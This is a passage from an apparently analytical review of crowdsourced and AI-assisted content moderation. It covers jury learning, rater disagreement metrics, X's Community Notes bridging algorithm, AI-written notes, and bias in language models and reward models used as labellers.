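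Suppose the model predicts that 10% of the LGBTQ raters in the dataset and 75% of the other raters would call the post with the reclaimed slur toxic. Suppose also that jurors vote yes or no, and that a 12-person jury marks a post as toxic if at least seven vote yes.

| Method | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the ten original raters | 6 to 4 for "toxic" | Remove |
| Soft label | 0.6 toxic | Depends on the threshold |
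| Jury with 2 LGBTQ members and 10 others | About 80% of juries mark it | Remove |
| Jury with 6 LGBTQ members and 6 others | About 13% of juries mark it | Keep |

Each person's predicted opinion is the same in both juries. The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Here, giving two more of the first jury's seats to LGBTQ people would reverse it, because slightly fewer than half of the juries with that makeup would mark the post.

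Gordon and colleagues trained the model on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. An ordinary classifier's predictions differed from an individual's rating by an average of 0.90 points, and the jury model's by 0.61. The improvement was largest for Black raters, for whom the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

Volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit then designed juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries analysed had, on average, 2.9 times the share of non-white people found among the dataset's raters. These juries reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's decisions, mainly on contested comments. Two raters of the same comment disagreed 46.4% of the time when the juries had reversed the decision, and 37.2% when they had not.

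The 13.6% figure probably overstates the effect of choosing different jurors, because the comparison changed the model as well as the jury. Even a jury with the same make-up as the original pool would reverse some of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Running the jury model once with each make-up would separate the two effects.

### Asking the targeted group

An operator may not recognise which group a post is about, especially if the post uses coded language. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used a language model to identify the groups that a post could harm. A second language model predicts, from the post and a description of a rater, how offensive that rater would find the post on a scale from 0 to 4. The system then uses the predictions for raters in the targeted group. Fleisig and colleagues argue that these people suffer the harm and are likely to know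 most about it.

The trial used the same collection of comments as the jury study. The average error in predicting the targeted group's mean rating fell from 0.76 with an ordinary model to 0.59. Most comments had only five raters, though, so that mean must often come from one or two people. The system also predicts ratings for the wrong people when its first step misidentifies the targeted group. In a check of 100 comments, this step named exactly the right groups for 58% and at least one right group for 81%. It most often missed groups defined by race.

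Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the method to find comments on which the targeted group and the majority probably disagree, so that moderators can review these comments or members of the group can rate them. They warn against using predictions instead of recruiting those members. They also note that the method is harder to apply when a post sets two groups against each other, for example by accusing members of one group of hurting another group.

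### Demographics and past answers

Juries chosen by demographics are useful only if people in the same group tend to judge posts alike. Drawing conclusions about individuals from a group's average is called the ecological fallacy. To measure how much group membership contributed to the jury model's predictions, Gordon and colleagues trained a version that was given raters' groups but not their individual identities. Its average error was 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary classifier and 0.61 for the full model. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the full model's improvement over the ordinary classifier.

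The remainder may reflect some raters' tendency to give higher scores than others, rather than knowledge of people's values. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each rater made predictions far more accurate. A jury of strict raters would remove more posts of every kind, whatever its members thought about a particular group.

In the study by Fleisig and colleagues, adding raters' demographics reduced the average error from 0.88 to 0.79. Adding survey answers about their experiences and opinions of online content instead reduced it by the same amount, and adding both reduced it to 0.69. No demographic detail helped by itself, as race left the error at 0.88 and gender and political leaning each raised it to 1.0. Extra information should not make predictions that much worse, so training was probably unstable and small differences between these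 figures are not reliable.

Full profiles also raise a privacy problem. More than 91% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to only one rater, so a profile identifies a person almost as well as an ID number would. Some of the gain from combining demographics with survey answers may come from the model learning to recognise individuals. Fleisig and colleagues found that three answers predicted ratings as well as the full list of demographics did: the rater's race, the kinds of social media they used, and whether they thought toxic posts were a problem. Collecting only those answers would expose raters less, but the platform would not learn which raters were LGBTQ or Muslim, which it needs to know to consult those groups when they are targeted.

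A 2025 competition tested newer models on similar tasks. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes its four datasets, none of which concerns moderation. Raters had judged whether replies were sarcastic or ironic, whether two questions meant the same thing, and whether one sentence followed from another. Fifteen teams predicted the raters' split on each item (a soft label), each rater's own answer, or both. The baseline always predicted the most common split or answer in the training data. Lower scores are better, and the scales for scoring predicted splits differ between datasets.

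| Dataset | Split: baseline | Split: best system | Individual answers: baseline | Individual answers: best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1.170 | 0.746 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Irony | 0.518 | 0.422 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Same meaning | 3.231 | 0.983 | 36.2% | 8.0% |
| One follows from the other | 0.595 | 0.233 | 34.5% | 12.4% |

The irony dataset is the most like moderation data, with yes-or-no labels from 506 crowd workers. There, the best system misjudged the share of raters who saw irony by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline. It predicted individual answers only 2.7 points better than the baseline, and no other system significantly improved on the baseline for individual answers. The large gains in the last two rows come from datasets in which the same four people labelled everything and explained their choices in writing. The leading systems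 used those explanations, but platforms rarely have such explanations.

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, was a large language model that received as many of a rater's earlier answers as would fit in its prompt. Those examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographics made almost no difference. Another team's smaller model did benefit from raters' nationality and ethnicity. A person's past answers therefore seem more useful than their demographics, at least for a model that can use them well. But every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well any system would predict a new user's views.

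### Scoring a classifier against every rater

Most tests of moderation classifiers use the majority's label as the correct answer and ignore the raters who disagreed. If six of ten people call a comment toxic, a classifier that labels it toxic is counted as fully correct, even though four people disagree. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposed comparing the classifier's decision with each person's answer, after allowing for carelessness and changes of mind.

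They estimated those lapses from about 100,000 cases in which someone had rated the same comment again, in a set of toxicity labels that Jigsaw released. If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability *f*, two of their answers will differ with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). For comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, repeated answers differed 29.1% of the time, which makes *f* about 17.6%. If the observed share of "toxic" answers is *p*, the share of people whose usual answer is "toxic" is then:

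(*p* − *f*) / (1 − 2*f*)

This is the formula for correcting a group's labelled share of violations, with both error rates set to *f*. For *p* = 0.6 it gives about 65%, so about 65% of raters would agree with a classifier that marks the comment as a violation, and the rest would disagree.

The researchers rescored a popular classifier from a public competition run on this dataset.

| Measure | Against the majority's label | Against individual raters |
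|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
| Precision | 52.7% | 51.4% |
| Recall | 82.7% | 49.9% |

Most of this fall comes from disagreement among the raters. A program that always gave the majority's answer would have a recall of only 49.4%, because about half of the "toxic" judgements were about comments that most raters accepted. The same kind of program got 99.7% of answers right on a test of whether people understood an ambiguous word in the same way.

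The paper describes the majority's answer as the best that any classifier could achieve, which is true of accuracy but not of the measures in the table. The competition classifier's recall was slightly higher than that of the majority's answer, and a classifier can also have a higher AUC. Suppose no rater calls any comment in one half of the data toxic, and 40% of raters call each comment in the other half toxic. The majority's answer is "acceptable" every time, so its AUC is 0.5. A classifier that scores each comment by the share of raters who call it toxic has an AUC of about 0.81.

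The correction for lapses is also incomplete. In 2,662 cases, someone had rated the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could see that person's usual answer directly. In these cases, the method closed only 27% of the gap between accuracy measured on single answers and accuracy measured on usual answers. It also treats any consistent answer as a genuine opinion, so a rater who always mistakes African American English for abuse counts as much as one who understands it. The adjusted scores therefore show how many raters would accept a classifier's decisions, but not how often the classifier follows a platform's rules.

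### Accuracy on disputed posts

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared majority labels, soft labels and separate outputs on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers trained a BERT classifier each way and counted its answer as correct if it matched the majority label.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per rater |
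|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with the label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful-or-offensive disputes | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The paper concludes that changes to training cannot solve the problem and that developers must change how they collect labels. But low accuracy on disputed posts is not clear evidence of failure. Suppose 58% of all possible raters would call a post hateful and 42% would call it offensive. When three of them split two to one, the chance that the majority chose "hateful" is also 58%. Even a model given every possible rater's opinion could match the majority label on such posts only 58% of the time, which is about how often these classifiers did.

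This test gives no credit for correctly predicting a dissenting rater's answers. The version with one output per rater also averaged the outputs for 106 raters to produce its answer, which largely restores the majority view that the method was meant to go beyond. Scoring each output against its own rater's answers, as the LeWiDi competition did, would show whether the model had learned the minority's views.

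The classifier's lower confidence in its mistakes is still useful. At 49.5% confidence, it could pass the post to a moderator, whereas a classifier with 71% confidence in its mistakes will often act on them.

The paper also reports that 42.6% of all disagreement in HateXplain is between "hateful" and "offensive", but that figure covers only the test set (405 of 950 disputed posts). If two-way disputes were spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, about a third would be between these two. The accompanying significance test instead compares how often raters disagreed about posts with each label, which was 67.9% for offensive, 50.5% for hateful and 35.5% for normal. Some of that difference is expected, because "offensive" is the middle category and raters can depart from it in two directions.

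There is better evidence that the raters had different standards and were not just careless. They had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and the highlights of pairs who chose different labels overlapped about as much as those of pairs who agreed. The study had three raters per post and no information about them, so it could not show whether their standards came from culture or personal taste.

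### Whose answer should count

Models that predict individual raters do best when their input identifies who judged a comment. In a test with 550 groups of ten raters, the jury model's average error in predicting a group's mean rating was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for an ordinary classifier. Gordon and colleagues attribute this gain to the model being given the ten people who had rated each comment. Nobody has rated a new post, so the platform has to choose whose answers to predict.

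A classifier that gives every rater in the dataset a vote reproduces the majority view of whoever happened to label the data. One that defers to the targeted group still needs a rule for when members of that group disagree. An operator who chooses the jury can make it more representative of the platform's users than the original pool was, or can deliberately exclude some of them. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator who picked racist jurors would get a racist classifier. They recommend that platforms publish the composition of their juries so that users can challenge it, and warn that a company could use a simulated jury to avoid blame for its own decisions.

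Jurors can also come only from the people who labelled the dataset. The moderators' jury designs sometimes asked for more people with a particular combination of race, gender and politics than the dataset contained, so the researchers left out about 4% of the requested juror descriptions. Simulated jurors cannot make up for this shortage, because their opinions are extrapolated from those of the people who took part. A platform could instead act only when real raters from opposing groups agree, as X does with Community Notes.

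## Field evidence on requiring agreement across opposing groups

A majority vote favours whichever side supplies more raters. A platform can counter this by giving each post to a politically mixed panel, or by counting ratings so that heavy approval from one side cannot make up for rejection by the other. X counts ratings this way in Community Notes, where users write short notes that appear beneath posts that may mislead and add context to them. The posts stay up.

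### Politically mixed panels

Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, told Mechanical Turk workers that a website was banning all political content and asked them to pick out the political posts. The website was invented, but the posts came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign. Two experts had already labelled the posts. Some workers saw only the question "Is this political?", while others applied Twitter's own policy. The analysis covers 468 workers and 1,149 posts.

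Individual workers correctly judged 69% to 73% of posts from accounts aimed at liberals and 83% to 84% of posts from accounts aimed at conservatives. The researchers then grouped the answers of two or three workers who had judged the same post, and counted the post as political if any of them did. Under Twitter's policy, these teams correctly judged 92% of the liberal-targeting posts and 94% of the conservative-targeting ones. The odds of a correct answer were 2.2 times as high for politically mixed teams as for politically uniform ones.

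This is weak evidence for mixed panels. The researchers formed the teams at random and did not control for team size. A team of three is more likely than a team of two to be mixed, and it also has an extra member who might spot a political post. The published figures don't fit the stated rule. If one "yes" is enough to label a post political, a team must catch at least as many political posts as its average member, but the paper reports that individuals caught 67% to 69% of them and teams only 35% to 41%. The rule also doesn't require the two sides to agree, because a single "yes" decides the label.

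In other studies, people in politically mixed groups judged or corrected misleading claims. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites 2021 work in which accuracy ratings from small, politically balanced groups predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (Juncosa, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) found that mixed teams wrote better notes on Republicans' posts but not on Democrats'. Working together also helped less when team members knew one another's politics.

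### How Community Notes scores a note

Twitter (now X) launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, it showed notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful, a rule that a large enough group of like-minded raters could satisfy alone. Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, replaced this rule with bridging-based ranking, which scores a note by how much approval it gets from raters who usually disagree with each other.

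Their model treats "helpful" as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as:

*μ* + *r* + *h* + (*p* × *q*)

Here *μ* is a constant for the whole site, *r* is the rater's leniency, *h* is the note's general helpfulness, and *p* and *q* are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. The product of *p* and *q* raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The model learns these positions without political labels, using only which raters tend to approve of the same notes, and in practice the axis largely follows political ideology. The site uses only *h* to decide whether to display a note.

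Suppose 80 of a note's 100 raters are on one side, at position 1, and the other 20 are on the opposing side, at position −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, the constant and every rater's leniency are 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from the larger side | 90% | 60% |
| Approval from the smaller side | 10% | 60% |
| Total approval | 74% | 60% |
| Note's position (*q*) | 0.4 | 0 |
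| General helpfulness (*h*) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

For note A, 0.5 + 0.4 gives the larger side's 90% approval and 0.5 − 0.4 gives the smaller side's 10%. The model attributes much of A's popularity to its position, so B ranks above A even though A has more total approval.

The ranking depends on where the model puts the middle of the axis. If it placed the larger side at 0.25 instead of 1, it could fit the same ratings of A with a position of 0.64 and a general helpfulness of 0.74, which is A's total approval. A would then come first again. The equation fits the ratings equally well in both cases, but a penalty on large values during training helps determine where the middle goes. The penalty is five times as heavy for general helpfulness as for positions, so the model attributes approval to viewpoint where it can.

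The 2022 version calculated each note's status in four steps:

1. Leave out raters with fewer than ten ratings and notes with fewer than five.
2. Fit the model. Provisionally label a note "helpful" if *h* is at least 0.40 and "not helpful" if it is −0.08 or lower. All other notes need more ratings.
3. Leave out raters whose early ratings matched these provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with people who had written too many poor notes.
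4. Fit the model again without them and apply the same thresholds.

Step 3 removed about half of the raters. Like schemes that weight reporters by their record, it can silence someone who was right when the consensus was wrong.

X has since added conditions, so a score above the threshold no longer guarantees immediate display. One filter blocks notes whose support comes mostly from one side, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of data from September 2025 to March 2026 by the think tank R Street Institute. X also delays some notes that seem likely to lose their helpful status later. This precaution had been set to delay at most 25% of the notes that would have kept the status, and X raised that limit to 60% in March 2025 (X, 2025).

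### Partisan raters and useful notes

Contributors choose which posts to annotate and which notes to rate, and their politics affect both choices. Allen, Martel and Rand studied this in *Birds of a feather don't fact-check each other* (2022). According to Wojcik and colleagues' summary of the finding, contributors tend to rate content from the opposing side rather than their own.

Judgements made from partisan motives can still be accurate. MIT Sloan reports that Allen, Martel and Rand gave professional fact-checkers 57 of the tweets that contributors had called misleading, and at least one fact-checker agreed in 86% of cases. This test is lenient because a tweet counted as misleading even if the other fact-checkers considered it accurate. It also leaves out misleading tweets that contributors did not flag.

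Bridging removes only some of this bias. It can reject an unfair note on a Republican's post, but it cannot add a note that nobody wrote on a misleading post by a Democrat. If one side writes twice as many good notes as the other, its opponents may receive twice as many corrections, even when every displayed note has support from both sides.

### Effects on belief and sharing

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users who were not note contributors. Those who saw notes chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than those who saw the tweet alone. For notes chosen by the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The share of Republicans who found the notes helpful was also about 10 percentage points higher for bridging than for the alternatives, and the share of Democrats was three points higher.

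The team used that survey to choose between algorithms, so the winning algorithm's result may be partly luck. A larger survey in April 2022 found a 26% reduction, but it included only notes with high bridging scores and so did not repeat the comparison with voting. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the chosen notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, so agreement among contributors from both sides does not guarantee equal approval among the wider public.

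Twitter also ran an experiment on the live site, randomly showing notes to some users and hiding them from others. Those who could see a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. This is the best evidence that the notes themselves change behaviour. Wojcik and colleagues think it understates the effect because their system sometimes misidentified who had seen a note.

Later studies are also favourable. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the programme's own staff, cites research that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. It also cites one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that put the average reduction in spread at 62%. Authoritative sources on vaccines are plentiful, so accuracy may be lower for breaking news.

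The reduction in total spread also depends on when the note arrives. If a post has already received 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, a note that cuts the rest by 46% reduces the total by only about 9%.

### Delay and notes that never appear

Notes often arrive late. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), in *The Trust-Consensus Paradox*, analysed a year of X's data for ISD, a research organisation that studies online harms. The median delay between a misleading post and a visible note was more than 15 hours. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton, only 10% of a sample of widely shared false claims received a visible note, after an average of 46 hours. R Street found a median of about six hours between the writing of a note and its verdict, but that figure excludes the time before anyone writes a note and the notes that never get a verdict.

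Most notes never appear. Fortune (2025) reported on a study that put the share at more than 90%, and R Street found that X displayed 8.9% of human-written notes. R Street blames a shortage of raters for most of the failures, but figures from Miller and colleagues suggest that disagreement between raters matters too. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings to qualify for display. Among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4% were rated "helpful" and 9.0% "not helpful". The remaining 81% had ten or more ratings but no verdict. Some may have needed more ratings, while others had probably divided the raters.

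R Street instead proposes measuring the share judged helpful among notes that received a verdict, which is 68.5% for human writers. This measure leaves out every note that the filter for one-sided support blocked, so it is weak evidence of how well bridging handles disputes.

X is least likely to display notes on politics. It displayed 5.7% of human-written notes on politics and 11.2% of those on celebrities and entertainment, according to R Street. De la Fuente and colleagues found that roughly half of the displayed notes concerned "soft news" such as culture and lifestyle, and that accurate, well-sourced notes on political events often went unpublished. Wojcik and colleagues had warned in 2022 that the system might end up working well only on trivial topics, though they had not seen this happen. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the programme's popularity depends on this caution,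 because people might trust it less if it displayed more notes on divisive subjects.

A low display rate could mean that X is suppressing good notes, or that partisans write more bad notes about politics. Telling these explanations apart would require checking the accuracy of unpublished notes topic by topic.

### Coordinated raters

Bridging makes it harder for one side to push a note through but easier to block one. In the example, 20 more supporters from the larger side would raise note A's total approval from 74% to 78%, but its general helpfulness only from 0.50 to 0.51. If 20 people with a history of siding with the smaller group all rejected note B, that group's approval would fall from 60% to 30%. The note's general helpfulness would then fall from 0.60 to 0.45, while its total approval would fall only from 60% to 50%.

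Columbia Journalism Review described apparent attempts to remove notes through coordinated ratings. An account called Shadow of Ezra had posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, and a note refuting it reached "helpful" status after about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost its status. The magazine's research centre found at least 20 other such appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel. Notes can also lose their status as ordinary ratings accumulate, so the timing does not prove that the appeal worked.

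The filter on raters' records offers some protection, because a new recruit has to rate at least ten notes and usually match the consensus before their ratings count. In March 2025, X also began using sudden bursts of ratings to predict whether a note would keep its status (X, 2025). This helps prevent notes from appearing and then vanishing, but holding them back for more ratings lengthens the delay.

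### Meta's version

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its partnership with professional fact-checkers in the United States and introduce its own Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. As on X, a note appears only if enough contributors who usually disagree rate it helpful, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). De la Fuente and colleagues report that Meta adopted X's published algorithm.

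In September 2025, a Meta executive said that more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes and that 6% had been published, or about 900 notes across three very large platforms. Outsiders cannot find out why the other 94% weren't published or whether contributors rate along party lines, because Meta doesn't release the notes or the ratings. TikTok doesn't release them for its similar programme, Footnotes, either.

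Meta has started testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, where it plans to replace fact-checkers if the tests go well. An axis learned from American raters may not suit a country with several parties, or one whose main divisions are ethnic or regional. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has pointed out that such programmes depend on active contributors and independent media, and called for safeguards in repressive countries. Where people fear punishment for criticising the government, it may be impossible to get approval from both sides of an argument.

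### Removal decisions and small minorities

Evidence about notes does not show that bridging would work for removing posts. A missing note leaves readers without context, but if removal required agreement, an abusive post would stay up until both sides condemned it. If agreement took as long as it did for notes on X, most of the people who would ever see the post might already have seen it by then.

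The two sides may agree about abuse more often than about misinformation. In the politics experiment by Enock and colleagues, participants flagged abuse of the other party almost as often as abuse of their own, but rarely flagged mild criticism of either. A rule that required flags from both sides could keep many abuse reports and discard most complaints about mild criticism. The rule would need a live trial, because on a platform each side may rarely see the abuse aimed at the other.

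Requiring agreement between two political sides can also leave out a group that neither represents. Suppose speakers of African American English make up 4% of the raters on each side. If none of them call a harmless post in the dialect abusive but 60% of the other raters on each side do, 57.6% of each side will call it abusive, and the model would treat this as broad agreement.

Adding more axes could help in principle, but the model is unlikely to learn one for a small group, because a group that supplies 4% of the ratings has little effect on the average prediction error, however strongly its members disagree with everyone else. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second axis, but it reduced that error only from 0.076 to 0.073, so they kept a single axis. *Whose Judgments Count?* argues more broadly that gaps in who takes part in crowdsourced moderation leave some people less protected from toxicity.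 If every group misreads the dialect, requiring agreement preserves the mistake, as would any other way of combining the same ratings.

### Notes written by AI

In September 2025, X began letting outside developers' AI systems propose notes, while human contributors continued to rate them. Li, De and colleagues (2025) had argued for this division of labour in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which its chatbot Grok drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions (*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, 2026).

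AI systems now write about half of the notes that readers see. Indicator, a news site, found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that in June the company's own system, the Community Writer, produced 52% by itself, and that AI writers have helped raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86%.

AI notes seem to pass the test of agreement more often than human notes, but the choice of posts may explain much of the difference. R Street found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes, about double the human rate. However, AI writers work from lists of posts on which users have already asked for a note or questioned the claim. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.07% of the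 AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones. Human notes on these posts were therefore displayed at about twice the rate of human notes in general.

The AI notes were also at a disadvantage because they usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The model gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18.

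The study concludes that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI notes' estimated advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning raters. A note can gain in general helpfulness without appealing equally to all groups if neutral and left-leaning raters like it more and right-leaning raters don't like it less.

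Rater bias can also enter through the Community Writer, because X trained parts of it on contributors' past ratings. One component predicts which posts will end up with a helpful note, and the system works on the most promising posts first. Another predicts whether raters will like a draft, and a third deletes published drafts that seem likely to fail. If the two sides seldom agree about a subject, the system could learn to avoid it, and later versions would have even fewer successful notes about it to learn from.

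X's limits on AI writers strengthen this incentive. The company calculates a writer's success rate by subtracting its unhelpful notes from its helpful ones and dividing by its total, leaving out notes with too few ratings. A writer with a rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. An AI writer can therefore submit far more notes if it avoids divisive subjects. AI writers show no sign yet of doing worse on politics, where X displayed 15.8% of their notes, but that figure excludes the posts they did not write notes on.

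Human ratings are still scarce. De la Fuente and colleagues found that participation had been roughly flat for two years. Indicator described research in which requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after Grok's launch, though the researchers could not establish that Grok was the cause. R Street calculates that AI writers use 304 ratings for each note displayed, compared with 908 for human writers, though the choice of posts probably accounts for some of the difference.

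## Tests of language models as replacement labellers

Human ratings are scarce and slow to collect, so platforms have begun to use language models for judgements that users, volunteers and paid workers used to make. A model can read a rule and a post and decide whether to remove the post, or it can label thousands of examples for training a smaller classifier that costs less to run. Both methods avoid partisan flaggers and careless workers. But language models learn what counts as offensive largely from people, so their labels may contain some of the same biases.

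### How people's judgements reach the model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, from which it can pick up common stereotypes. They then adjust it with preference ratings, in which people choose the better of two answers to the same question. Developers usually use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the kinds of answer people chose. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which requires someone to decide what is harmful.

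This later training can make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. Amin and colleagues compared versions of Ministral 3, a family of language models, from before and after the training, asking each to estimate what share of a group would find a comment toxic. The later versions' estimates varied about a tenth as much, but on average they were generally further from the group's real opinion.

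User reports can also reach a language model through its prompt. In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) told two older models, GPT-3.5 and FlanT5-XXL, that a certain percentage of people had labelled a post hateful. The percentage influenced the models' own labels. A platform that includes the number of reports in its prompt may therefore give a coordinated group of reporters some control over the model's label.

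Finally, a platform needs human labels to check the model's work. A model that shares those people's biases will pass the check.

### Reward models and African American English

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models for bias against African American English (AAE). It took 1,843 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used software to rewrite the questions and answers with grammar and spelling typical of AAE. A reward model was correct if it gave the preferred answer the higher score. Average accuracy fell from about 78% on the original text to 74% on the AAE version, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

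Some of the mistakes concerned safety. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly ranked a refusal above an answer that gave out a PIN. After the software removed the word "is" from the question and rewrote the answers, the model ranked the answer with the PIN higher.

All 17 also gave lower average scores to the AAE answers than to the same answers in standard English, even when the question was in AAE. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to avoid the dialect.

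The evidence is much weaker for text that people wrote. Mire and colleagues also tested the reward models on 2,365 AAE texts, mostly tweets, paired with standard English versions written by people. Six models favoured standard English, nine favoured AAE, and two showed no significant preference. The translation software's output may have scored badly partly because it was awkward, since AAE-speaking linguistics students had rated one of the two tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the test on human writing was also flawed, because reward models normally score answers to questions and these texts had no accompanying questions.

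Even the clearer results do not show that raters disliked AAE. The dialect is rare in the datasets used to train reward models, so the models may have learned too little about it. The language models that reward models are built on may also already be biased. To isolate the raters' effect, someone would have to train two reward models on the same answers, with ratings from different groups of people. Mire and colleagues also did not test whether a reward model's bias affects a language model's moderation decisions.

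### Four studies with different answers

Studies that compare models' labels with people's seem to contradict one another, but much of the apparent conflict arises because they measured different things. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) found little sign that models favour any demographic group. *The Effects of Demographic Instructions on LLM Personas* (Magnossão de Paula, Culpepper and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested agreed more with women than with men. *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (Das, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported bias in all four models tested. Amin and colleagues found that a model could predict a group's average opinion better than a small sample of the group's members could.

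| Study | Models | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Model's label and each rater's label | Small differences between groups, in varying directions |
| Magnossão de Paula and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 | Model's labels and those of women and men | All agreed slightly more with women |
| Das and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Same model told to be two different people | 1.7% to 12.4% of labels changed |
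| Amin and colleagues | GPT, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families | Model's estimate of a group's opinion and its members' ratings | One estimate about as accurate as three to five ratings |

These models date from 2024 or earlier, except for some that Amin and colleagues tested, so the results may not hold for the models that platforms use now.

Brown and colleagues collected 75,223 model labels on four datasets, including the Wikipedia Detox comments. They compared raters by gender, education and, where the data allowed, race. The results ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, apparently on a scale where 0.5 means that a model is equally likely to agree with either of two groups. On that scale, a value of 0.55 would mean that a model that agreed with 70% of one group's labels agreed with about 74% of the other's.

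The direction of these differences changed with the dataset. The models agreed more with white raters about whether comments were offensive and whether emails were polite, but more with non-white raters about whether a different set of posts was toxic. Within each dataset, the three models usually agreed more with the same group. Brown and colleagues suggest that the differences come from the raters or the task, though the models could also share a bias that appears only on certain kinds of text.

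The level of disagreement among raters was a far better predictor of a model's agreement with them than demographics were. This is partly because any label will match five of ten people who split evenly over a comment, while a label can match all ten when they are unanimous.

Magnossão de Paula and colleagues used 7,958 tweets, each labelled as sexist or not by three women and three men. The models' labels agreed more with the women's than with the men's, by 0.03 to 0.04 in Krippendorff's alpha. The models may have learned to label tweets more as women do, but the men's labels may also have been less consistent, which would lower any model's agreement with them. A gap this small is compatible with the results of Brown and colleagues.

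Neither study tested how well a model applies a platform's full rules. Brown and colleagues asked only whether a text was toxic, or how offensive or polite it was. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues gave a short definition that counted tweets criticising sexism as sexist content, which would be a poor rule for deciding what to remove. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, detailed guidelines made human raters agree much more often. Written rules may help language models too. They also let a platform change a rule without collecting thousands of new labels. But a model still has to interpret words such as "disrespectful", and its interpretation comes from its training.

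### Telling a model whom to imitate

A platform might try to correct a model's leaning by giving it a persona, such as a woman over 45. Magnossão de Paula and colleagues tested this on their five models. The table shows each model's agreement with the women and men who labelled the tweets.

| Model | No persona: women | No persona: men | Told it is female: women | Told it is female: men | Told it is male: women | Told it is male: men |
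|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.415 | 0.371 | 0.398 | 0.358 | 0.404 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4 | 0.365 | 0.325 | 0.401 | 0.360 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4o | 0.228 | 0.191 | 0.234 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.172 |
| Mistral | 0.353 | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.326 | 0.330 | 0.293 |
| Qwen | 0.378 | 0.345 | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.382 | 0.347 |

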